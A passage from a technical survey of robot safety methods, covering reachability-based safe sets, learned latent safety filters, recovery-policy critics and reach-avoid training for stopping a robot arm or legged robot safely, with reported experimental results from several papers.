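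The extra speed is still useful for small problems. Engineers have usually computed the set once, in advance, and had the robot look up values while it worked. If the robot picks up a heavier glass, the stored set may no longer be correct. A solver that takes 16 milliseconds can recompute it during the movement. However, 31 points spread over a metre are 3.3 centimetres apart, only slightly less than the 5-centimetre margins in the braking example.

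Splitting a problem into smaller ones can save far more. If a hand moves sideways and upwards with separate limits on each motion, two grids of 2,601 points each can replace one of 6.8 million. Bansal and colleagues describe such methods for quadrotor drone models with six and ten variables. The problem is harder to split when the hand carries a full glass, because whether the glass spills depends on the combined acceleration in all directions. The engineer can treat the effect of one motion on the other as a disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but rejects some safe states.

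None of this comes close to covering a humanoid. The Unitree G1 that Chen and colleagues use has 37 degrees of freedom and therefore at least 74 state variables. Sun and colleagues judge exact reach-avoid computation impractical for such robots, so they learn an approximation from simulated stops.

### What a guarantee assumes

Even an exact solution guarantees safety only for the model the engineer put in. Suppose the model assumes the arm can brake at 2 m/s², but the real arm manages only 1.5 m/s². By the model's calculation, a hand moving at 1 m/s, 0.30 m from the edge, can stop 5 cm short of it, but the real hand will overrun the edge by about 3 cm. An error in the camera's estimate of the distance could also cause an overrun. Engineers therefore often treat uncertain quantities as disturbances with a stated range.

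The engineer chooses the range by judgement, and the guarantee holds only within it. If the engineer allowed only for a light bump and someone walks into the arm, the guarantee no longer applies. A wider range covers more accidents but shrinks the set of safe states, possibly to nothing. People's movements are especially hard to bound. Someone 3 m from the shelf reaches it in 3 seconds at 1 m/s and in 2 seconds at 1.5 m/s, so a put-down that takes 2.5 seconds would be safe if the assumed top speed is 1 m/s but unsafe if it is 1.5 m/s.

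The method can also be too cautious about disturbances. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it allows an uncertain quantity to jump from one value to another at any instant, which may be far too pessimistic for a quantity that stays constant, such as the weight of a sealed bottle. They also let the adversary respond to the robot's action as the robot takes it. Both choices make the computed danger zone larger than necessary, which is safer than making it too small.

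Such caution does not protect against a failure the developer forgot to list. If F includes going past the edge but omits spilling, V will classify a hand holding a glass full to the brim as safe at 0.30 m from the edge, and the recommended full braking will spill water.

Numerical approximation adds further errors. On a finite grid, standard methods for computing the viability kernel may label unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. The method in that paper errs only on the cautious side at any grid resolution. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain. Some published theorems connecting the sign of V to safety also had gaps. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) supply the missing conditions in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi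 Reachability Analysis*, one on the disturbances and one on whether the target and failure sets include their own boundaries. They do not consider the gaps an immediate concern for practitioners. Their counterexamples involve states where V is exactly zero, so an engineer can avoid them by requiring V to be clearly positive.

V and W are defined for a robot that always chooses the best possible action. A real fallback policy may choose worse ones, so its stoppability in a given state can be low even where W is positive. More training may help in that case, because a successful response exists. Where W is negative, training cannot produce a policy that guarantees the stop against the assumed disturbances. The developer then has to slow the task policy down, trigger the stop earlier, or accept a different end state, such as holding the glass until the shelf is clear.

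## Learning safe sets from experience and camera images

Computing safety values exactly requires a formula for how the state changes and a state with only a few variables. Neither is available when a robot observes a glass of water or a bag through a camera. Nobody has a usable equation for every way water can slosh or a bag can crumple, and even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with recorded experience and the grid of states with a neural network.

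Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, the margin to failure ℓ(s) and the next state s′. The network learns Q(s, a), which here means the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. For each step, the training program computes the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation, using the network's current estimate for s′, and adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the result. An arm has too many possible movements to compare them all, so a second network learns to output the action with the highest Q. After training, the first network serves as the monitor and the second as the fallback policy.

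### Discounting the safety equation

The network is learning from its own estimates, so training could settle on one of the plain safety equation's false solutions, such as −10 m everywhere, and stay there. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a time-discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

With γ at 0.9, a tenth of every target comes from the current margin, which doesn't depend on the network's estimate of V. The value of −10 m is no longer a solution, because where the margin is 0.2 m, the right-hand side gives −8.98 m. The update is now a contraction, meaning it always brings estimates closer together. If two estimates of V differ by at most 1 m, they differ by at most 0.9 m after one update and 0.35 m after ten. Exact updates therefore lead to the same answer from any starting point. A neural network only approximates these updates, so its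 answer may still be somewhat off.

The discounted V is no longer the closest approach to failure, because later failures count for less. It is never lower than the true value and is often higher. For example, the hand that is 0.20 m from the edge and moving towards it at 1 m/s cannot stop in time, and its true value is −0.05 m. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the discounted value is −0.045 m for a γ of 0.99, just above zero for 0.9, and +0.042 m for 0.8. At the two lower values of γ, even a perfectly trained network would classify this unsafe state as safe.

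Engineers can limit this error by choosing a γ close to 1 and intervening while V is still clearly positive. Nakamura and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 or 0.4 in their manipulation experiments, though they cite numerical errors and delays as the reasons.

The reach-avoid value W, which also requires the robot to reach a target, can be discounted too. The engineer mixes in the smaller of the failure margin ℓ(s) and the target margin g(s), instead of ℓ(s) alone. This reverses the direction of the error. The discounted W is never higher than the true W, so discounting can miss states from which a stop is possible but cannot wrongly add others. The camera-based filters below mostly learn V, so they can keep a robot out of failure but do not teach it to put down what it is holding.

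### Latent Safety Filters

Nakamura and colleagues solve the discounted equation inside a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next. They call the result a Latent Safety Filter. In their main test, a Franka arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any.

They first recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person used it to pick up the bag without spilling, and in 150 the person spilled some. They then trained the world model on these recordings. An encoder turns each pair of images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that represents the scene. A second part of the model predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the robot's actions.

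People then marked the images that showed spilled sweets, and a small classifier learned to output a positive margin ℓ(z) for safe images and a negative one for failures. The labellers only had to recognise a spill, because solving the safety equation identifies which earlier movements made it inevitable.

To solve it, the training program starts from a recorded image, tries actions in the world model and learns V from the predicted outcomes. The robot doesn't move, so it can't spill anything. Prediction errors build up over time, so Nakamura and colleagues cut each predicted sequence off after 25 steps in one of their simulated tasks.

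While the robot is running, the filter checks each action the task policy proposes, 15 times a second. It predicts the latent state the action would lead to, and the fallback policy takes over unless that state's value is above the threshold.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They started the car in 250 states from which the exact solution avoids a collision. The filter that worked from images avoided a collision from 240 of these states, and a filter that received the car's true position and heading did so from 246.

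In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect that they had fallen until step 28. A comparison method that learned the risk of failure was very sensitive to its threshold. It toppled blocks in 28% of runs at one setting, while at a stricter setting it still toppled them in 22% and left the task unfinished in 70%.

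For the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad task policy. They taught it to lift the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, then unsealed the bag. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter also did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The results are encouraging, but 15 runs is a small sample, and a robot that spills in about a quarter of its runs is not safe.

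An abrupt switch from one policy to another could itself spill a full glass, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned values to correct the proposed action smoothly.

### Choosing what to avoid at run time

A Latent Safety Filter covers only the failures that people labelled before training. If a robot is halfway through a task when it refuses to put a wine bottle on a particular rack, it may have to avoid an outcome that nobody labelled. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time with a photograph of the unwanted outcome.

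AnySafe encodes the photograph as a latent state and measures how similar the present state is to it. The margin to failure is the negative of that similarity, so it falls as the scene looks more like the photograph. Comparing raw latent states works poorly because two images can look alike in ways unrelated to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train an extra network, the projector, to pick out what matters, such as the positions of objects. During training they use random images from the recordings as the failure to avoid, so one network learns V for many possible photographs.

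AnySafe still needs a threshold for how similar is too similar. It sets one using conformal calibration, a statistical method that works from labelled examples. Here the examples are pairs of images that count as the same failure, and AnySafe chooses the threshold so that it catches, say, 90% of them. The method guarantees at least that rate on average for new pairs from the same source. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, but AnySafe applies the threshold to V, which has errors of its own.

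In the simulated car task, AnySafe kept the car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single fixed obstacle. But its monitor classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for the fixed filter. Without the projector, AnySafe's rate rose to 48%.

A physical Franka arm had to sweep chocolates across a table without pushing them into the region shown in the photograph. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps that headed for such regions, and the chocolates came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also recognised a region between two that fixed filters had been trained on, which none of the fixed filters did. However, it can only handle outcomes like those in the world model's training images, so a photograph of a bottle on a rack may not help if no training image shows one.

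### A safe set for one particular policy

V describes what the best possible actions could achieve, whereas *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) estimates whether one imitation-learned policy will succeed from the current state. This estimate is closer to stoppability, which also depends on the policy in use.

TAIL-Safe scores every moment on whether the object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and how good a grasp the gripper could get. A small network weights the three factors, because the gripper inevitably blocks the camera's view as it closes. When Ahmed and Begum weighted all three equally, the monitor classified no successful run as safe. A Q-function estimates the lowest score the run will reach from that moment on, and a negative value predicts failure.

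Learning this requires many failures, which Ahmed and Begum collected in simulation. They took 100 photographs of the real scene and turned them into a digital twin, a realistic 3D copy, in about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed.

When Q is negative for a proposed action, TAIL-Safe shifts the action in the direction in which Q rises fastest:

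a ← a + 0.05 × ∇ₐQ / ‖∇ₐQ‖

It repeats this until Q is no longer negative, and halts after ten attempts. The method works only if Q slopes clearly towards better actions. Ahmed and Begum therefore train Q to peak at actions from successful runs and fall away smoothly around them, and limit its steepness. The correction succeeded from 20% of 200 unsafe states with neither measure, 35% with only the limit on steepness, and 100% with both.

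TAIL-Safe was tested on two tasks with a Franka arm, picking up a sweet and placing it in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 20 to 25% of runs on its own and in 100% with TAIL-Safe, both in simulation and in 50 physical runs per task. The baseline figures can't be exact, since 25% of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes, but the improvement is too large for that to matter much.

The result holds only for disturbances like those in training. The predictions became unreliable when Ahmed and Begum moved objects more than 5 centimetres or turned them more than 30 degrees. Even within the trained range, the digital twin predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. A high Q means only that the robot will probably finish its task. To predict whether it could put the sweet back, an engineer would instead have to collect and score runs of a policy that puts it back.

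*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis from November, used a learned filter to correct the walking commands of a humanoid, the Unitree G1, as it headed towards a bin. In simulation, a filter with a camera and LiDAR cut the collision rate from 49% to 18%. Before any training on real data, the physical robot hit the bin in 8 of 10 layouts with a camera-only filter, and in 2 of 10 with both sensors. A separate controller handles balance, so these tests do not show whether the robot could stop safely in mid-step.

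### Errors on unfamiliar states

None of these learned sets guarantees that the robot will be safe. The world model, the failure classifier and the value network can each be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how the errors combine. In their tests, the filter still prevented spills when they swapped the red Skittles bag for a green or purple one, or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the filter stepped in before the spill, but too late or with the wrong movement. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the model's predictions of how a bag moves did not carry over to them.

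Unfamiliar states can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model on recordings without any right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. This kind of error restricts the robot's movement somewhat. Mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one is much worse, because the robot carries on until no action can keep it safe.

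*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model was used to predict what would happen there, the predicted car jumped out of the region to a safe place. Training can make such errors worse because it looks for the actions with the highest predicted value, and an impossible escape has a very high predicted value.

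Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unpredictability as a failure in its own right. They train several networks to predict the next latent state from the same recordings. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement u serves as a measure of uncertainty. The margin becomes:

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the largest disagreement allowed and κ is a scaling constant. The fallback policy then learns to avoid known failures and states that the model can't predict.

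Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy alone failed in 41% of runs, compared with 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened far more often, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 failed runs on a physical arm playing Jenga, and fewer towers collapsed with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

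UNISafe sets ε by conformal calibration. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar situation, because nobody has a representative sample of those. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, but a stop may well begin in an unfamiliar one, for example after a glass has slipped sideways in the gripper.

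Disagreement also doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed low and the car crashed. Ahmed and Begum used disagreement among five copies of a task policy to predict failures, but this did barely better than guessing because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

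Cao and Bansal measure the model's errors directly by comparing, at each step, the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius. On the slippery patch the errors grew, the radius widened, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

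They also prove a limit on how often the true error exceeds the radius. The limit holds with a chosen probability for runs that resemble the calibration runs, but it applies to prediction errors, not crashes. The method also needs some errors to appear before the danger does. They may appear early enough when a glass gradually slides in the gripper, but not when it suddenly slips out.

### Information that never reaches the filter

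Some failures depend on things that an ordinary camera cannot show, such as temperature. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials when it used only an ordinary camera, but prevented it in every trial when an infrared camera was added.

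In a second experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle filled with rice. The camera-based model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues found that infrared images could help even if the robot had them only during training, and that calibrating the threshold for intervening helped with spills. Both measures made the robot more cautious. A robot carrying an opaque mug can't see what is inside it either, but a force sensor in its wrist might detect whether the mug is full.

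The encoder can also lose information that the camera did capture. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. Their fallback policy only braked. They labelled an action hazardous if the ball touched anything during the action or the braking that followed, which is the right kind of label for predicting whether a stop will succeed.

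They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The block was visible in the images, but a filter that used the world model's own latent state distinguished none of the pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs distinguished to only 10%. A separate encoder trained purely on the safety labels reached 86%.

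Calibration did not reveal the problem. Mootz and colleagues took one hazardous action from each of 598 held-out runs and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest danger score the classifier gave them. A new hazard from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. In the tests, all three filters let through close to 2% of hazards, but most of those hazards did not involve the block. The filter that used the world model's latent state let through 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 2.9% for the filter with its own encoder.

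It also blocked 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the filter with its own encoder. When a planner steered the ball towards a goal, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals with the filter that had its own encoder, the same as with no filter, but only 39% with the other. An engineer should therefore calibrate and test separately for each kind of failure that matters, such as drops, spills and collisions with people. The 2% limit also applies only to random actions like those in the recordings, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the actions a planner chooses.

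## Training a recovery policy with reinforcement learning

When a safety filter intervenes, another policy has to take control. Much of the work on training that policy with reinforcement learning builds on *Recovery RL*, the two-policy method from Thananjeyan and colleagues. They credit the idea of a second controller to earlier systems. Some switched to a safety controller derived from reachability analysis, which required a model of how the robot moves. Others trained a policy to return the robot all the way to its starting state. Recovery RL instead learns what is dangerous from recorded accidents, and returns the robot only to a nearby safe state.

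### The safety critic

Thananjeyan and colleagues call the Q-function that estimates risk the safety critic. At each step, the software records c = 1 if the robot has broken a safety constraint, for example by toppling a block, and c = 0 otherwise. An attempt ends at the first violation. The critic estimates the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ and so on, where γ is the discount. This risk satisfies the equation

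Risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Risk(s′, a′)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The risk is 1 if the robot has just broken a constraint, and otherwise γ times the average risk at the next step. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher risk estimate, which makes the robot more cautious.

The developer also sets a threshold ε. State-action pairs with a risk of at most ε form the safe set, and all others form the recovery set. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that would put the current state-action pair in the recovery set. Because the critic scores the action as well as the state, the robot can reject a dangerous move before making it.

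The recovery policy learns to choose the action with the lowest risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two methods. In one, a network outputs the action directly, and training adjusts the network to lower the critic's risk estimate. In the other, the robot learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan several steps ahead, choosing the actions with the lowest total risk.

### The critic's horizon

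The discount and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. In one of their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. An accident certain to happen in five steps scores 0.8⁵, or 0.33, which is high enough to trigger recovery. One six steps away scores only 0.26, so the critic has a horizon of five steps. By the same calculation, the settings for their other tasks give horizons of two to eight steps.

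That is far too short for setting down a glass. At ten commands per second, a four-second put-down takes 40 steps. For an accident 40 steps away to reach the threshold of 0.3, the discount would have to be about 0.97, the fortieth root of 0.3.

| Steps until a certain accident | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with a discount of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
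| Risk with a discount of 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if the discount is too high, the estimated risk spreads across so many states that the critic hardly distinguishes safe ones from unsafe ones. Keeping the discount at 0.8 and lowering the threshold to 0.0001 instead would not work, because a network's errors are likely to be much larger than that.

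The discount also combines how likely an accident is and how soon it will happen in a single number. With a discount of 0.8, a risk of 0.26 could mean a certain accident in six steps or a one-in-three chance of an accident at the next step. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid this by counting every accident within a chosen number of steps equally, so the threshold is a probability. They also prove that the total chance of an accident stays below a limit if the thresholds for all the steps add up to no more than that limit. For a limit of 5% over 100 steps, the threshold could be 0.05% at each step, though they note that an even split is usually too cautious. The proof covers problems small enough for a table of all states and actions, and it requires the robot to check the risk correctly. Their larger experiments used simulated environments, including an Atari game.

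### Learning from recorded accidents

A critic needs examples of accidents to learn from. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these examples before the robot started learning its task, so that they could supervise the accidents. For the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its commands once it was close. The 20,000 steps recorded for this task included only 363 violations.

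Without this pretraining, Recovery RL did much worse at extracting the block. Performance fell much less when the critic and recovery policy were pretrained but stopped learning once the task began. Pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps still worked well, but using fewer made performance significantly worse. If violations were as common in those 1,000 steps as in the full set, there were about 18 of them. A developer could afford to drop 18 cheap glasses to collect that many examples, though a task with more kinds of accident would presumably need more.

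Once the robot starts learning its task, takeovers can prevent the task policy from learning from its own proposals. Suppose it proposes to carry the glass past the edge of the shelf, and the recovery policy draws the glass back instead. If the software records only the recovery action, the task policy learns nothing about its proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore relabels the step, storing the proposed action together with what happened next. The task policy then learns that proposing to go past the edge makes no progress. The critic and the recovery policy still learn from the action the robot carried out. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

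Goodall and Belardinelli argue that relabelling does not fully solve the problem. If the critic wrongly allows unsafe actions early in training, the task policy can keep proposing them because they earned high rewards. Their method gives rejected actions a value of zero instead. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that relabelling suits algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, but biases algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the policy in training chose every action. PPO is a common choice for legged robots. SafeExplorer corrects the bias by updating the task policy only on actions that policy chose, while still counting the rewards that followed a takeover.

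A developer who adds a fallback policy to a finished VLA can ignore this debate, because the task policy is no longer learning and so there is nothing to relabel.

### What the experiments found

Three of Recovery RL's six simulated tasks involved steering a point around obstacles or through a maze, and a fourth involved a maze that the robot could observe only through images. In the other two, a gripper had to extract a red block without toppling any blocks, and one of these added a second arm that moved in and out of the gripper's way and had to be avoided. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train a single policy for both performance and safety, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot violates a constraint. They also compared it with a policy that ignored the constraints.

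The Recovery RL paper scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. In the block tasks, only the version that planned ahead did clearly better than the earlier methods, possibly because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. The score suits a robot that is supposed to finish its work, but a robot that always stopped safely and never finished would score 1, however many accidents it avoided.

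The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use an overhead camera to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored 3 times better than the next best method, but the comparison included only the policy without constraints and one of the five earlier safety methods, with three runs of each.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. In most of the simulated tasks it usually was:

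| Task | Recovery policy learned directly | Recovery policy that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Block extraction with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

When the gripper toppled a block, the critic had nearly always triggered a takeover, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the accident. The takeover may have come too late, since the settings for that task give a horizon of only four to six steps. On the surgical robot, the critic never triggered recovery before a violation, so better recovery skills would not have helped.

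Later critics miss fewer unsafe situations. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction, and the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. In tests, a physical Franka arm learned to plug in a USB connector during three-hour sessions. With the same recovery policy, the arm averaged 35 unsafe events per session with an ordinary critic and 15 with SEVI. The success rate after training also rose, from 68% to 83%.

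*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict the next few steps under the task policy and check them for failures. Replacing the world model with Recovery RL's critic increased the number of failed episodes in four simulated tasks by between 14% and 92%, with the largest increase in a task with a rolling ball. On a physical Franka arm, the full method reduced failures during training by 73.1% compared with training without protection.

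Li and colleagues' recovery policy also caused fewer failures than a planner that used the same world model, whereas in Recovery RL's block tasks, planning worked better than a learned policy. This may be because they trained their policy with demonstrations of escapes from near-failures, while Recovery RL's learned policy had only the critic's estimates to guide it. A developer who wants a robot to set objects down should therefore probably record people doing so from awkward positions, rather than rely on the robot to discover how.

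### Why low risk is not enough for a stop

Minimising risk favours a recovery policy that keeps holding a glass over one that sets it down. Holding the glass just outside the shelf breaks no constraint, while setting it down carries a small risk of hitting the shelf. If the grip will slip after ten minutes, the fall is 6,000 steps away at ten commands per second, so with a discount factor of 0.8 it adds almost nothing to the discounted risk.

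The switching rule is also unsuitable for stopping a robot. Recovery RL applies it at every step, so the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that the critic accepts. Near the threshold, control may switch back and forth repeatedly, as Shithil and Liu report for early in their training. Once a robot has refused a task, the fallback policy has to keep control until the robot reaches the safe end state.

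Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk when the two policies work together, on the assumption that the task policy will resume. After a refusal, the critic should instead estimate the risk when the fallback policy alone acts from then on. Goodall and Belardinelli also define risk this way, but because the combined estimate can cause unnecessary takeovers. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a critic for a legged robot that also estimates risk under the recovery policy alone. Its training penalises errors unequally to discourage the critic from classifying dangerous states as safe.

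SafeExplorer comes closer to a stop because its recovery policy aims for a specific state, an upright standing pose. Whenever the robot strays too far from that pose, a controller that Daneshmand and colleagues prepared in advance steers it back. In simulation, this reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 for the four-legged Unitree Go1 and 255 for a simpler two-legged runner, compared with ordinary PPO. On a third robot, the four-legged Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, so the controller's average stoppability over the states in which it took control was at most about 91%. Once the robot is upright again, however, SafeExplorer returns control to the task policy.

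### Rewarding arrival as well as safety

A reach-avoid objective gives the policy a reason to finish the put-down. For one particular policy π, the equation for the reach-avoid value W no longer needs a search over actions:

W(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), W(s′) } }

As before, ℓ and g are the failure and target margins, and s′ is the next state. If the policy holds the glass 20 centimetres from its resting place forever, g stays at −0.2 m, so W is −0.2. If it instead sets the glass down, staying at least 3 centimetres from any failure and finishing 2 centimetres inside the target set, W is 0.02. A policy that maximises W will therefore set the glass down.

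In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a reach-avoid value for a single policy on a Unitree Go1, which ran among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. They first trained the policy to run to a goal and recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of it. They then trained a network on these recordings to predict whether the policy would reach the goal without a collision. The discount of 0.999999 reduces the weight of an outcome 40 steps away by only about 0.004%, so the network does not have the short horizon of Recovery RL's critic.

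He and colleagues also had to choose the two margins so that a collision never scores better than failing to arrive. If both margins are distances in metres, as in the glass example, a put-down that pushes the glass 1 centimetre into the shelf has a W of −0.01, which is higher than the −0.2 for holding the glass, although the collision is worse. If no put-down can succeed, a policy that maximises W might therefore hit the shelf. To prevent this, He and colleagues put both margins on a scale from −1 to 1 and give a collision the worst possible score.

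A collision would normally make the margin jump from safe to failed in a single step. He and colleagues smoothed this jump by marking the ten steps up to each collision as increasingly dangerous. The robot then collided in 5.7% of simulated runs, compared with 14.7% without the smoothing.

When the network predicts that the task policy will fail, the robot searches for a new velocity that the network rates as safe and that brings it as close to the goal as possible. A recovery policy then makes the robot adopt that velocity quickly. In training, the robot started at speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second and at tilts of up to 30 degrees, to match the conditions in which the recovery policy might have to take over. Similarly, if a policy that sets down a glass always starts training with the arm at rest and the glass upright, it will not learn what to do when a refusal comes while the arm is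 moving or pouring.

Adding the recovery policy cut the collision rate in simulation from 21.7% to 5.7%. But the success rate rose only from 77.3% to 79.1%, while the share of runs that timed out rose from 1.0% to 15.2%. In effect, most of the avoided collisions became timeouts. The reach-avoid value predicted trouble well, but the recovery policy only learned to follow velocity commands. On the physical robot, the system reached the goal in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs at each of three sites. He and colleagues trained the value with stationary obstacles, and warn that a fast-moving one could still hit the robot.

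In Agile But Safe, the robot's target is the navigation goal and the task policy resumes after each recovery, so the robot does not learn to disengage. To adapt the method, a developer would make the safe end state the target and collect episodes in which the fallback policy takes over partway through a task. The developer would then train the fallback policy itself to raise W, and let it keep control until the robot reaches the safe end state.

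A simpler option is the ordinary reward of 1 for reaching the safe end state, but the discount matters there too. At the start of a 40-step put-down, that reward is worth 0.67 with a discount of 0.99 but only 0.0001 with a discount of 0.8, which is too little to learn from.

### Recovery as a correction to a frozen model

Training a whole VLA to recover is expensive and may make it worse at its original tasks. *ReCoVLA*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network, called a residual policy, to correct it. The robot carries out the sum of the two outputs:

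action = VLA's action + correction

The system trains a separate residual policy for each kind of failure it finds in simulation, such as dropping an object or putting it in the wrong container. A vision-language model looks at recordings of failed attempts and identifies the type of failure, the objects involved and which parts of the reward are relevant. The four possible parts reward the robot for moving closer to an object, grasping it, placing it and closing a lid. A program then combines the relevant parts into a reward and sets when each one applies. For example, the robot gets no reward for moving an object towards its destination until it has grasped it.

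The experiments used a Fetch robot, a mobile base with one arm, on three tasks with 20 trials each. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 36.7% to 66.7%. It reached only 48.3% when all the relevant parts of the reward applied from the start instead of in stages. The residual policies had a success rate of 61.7% on the physical robot without further training.

ReCoVLA is designed to finish the task, which can lead to the wrong behaviour during a stop. In a further simulated test, a robot with both hands full of wood dropped a stick so that it could open a door. Adding a correction to the VLA's action is also a poor fit for a refusal, because that action still serves the forbidden task and the residual policy would have to cancel it at every step. If the vision-language model doesn't recognise the failure, the VLA carries on, whereas a robot that is trying to stop should hold still.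 The vision-language model's checks are also slow, because it works from five images taken 15 seconds apart.

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes a system that also leaves the task policy unchanged. It makes a small correction when the risk is moderate and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is high. In a simulated task where an arm had to move an object past a wall, the number of runs without a collision rose from 9 to 130 out of 150, and the success rate rose from 90% to 95.3%. For a refused task, only the full takeover would be suitable.

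ReCoVLA's staged rewards may be more useful than its corrections for teaching a robot to stop safely. A developer could use a similar reward to train a separate fallback policy to set down the glass. The policy would receive reward for lowering the glass only when it is over a clear patch of shelf, for opening the gripper only once the base touches the shelf, and for withdrawing only once the glass stands on its own.

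## Training a reset policy that can undo what the robot has done

A reset policy returns the robot and its surroundings to their starting state. If the task began with a glass standing on a shelf, the policy has to learn to put it back there. Researchers developed reset policies for reset-free learning rather than for stopping safely. A robot that learns by trial and error attempts its task thousands of times, and someone normally has to put everything back after each attempt. Reset-free learning aims to remove most of that work.

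### How Leave No Trace works

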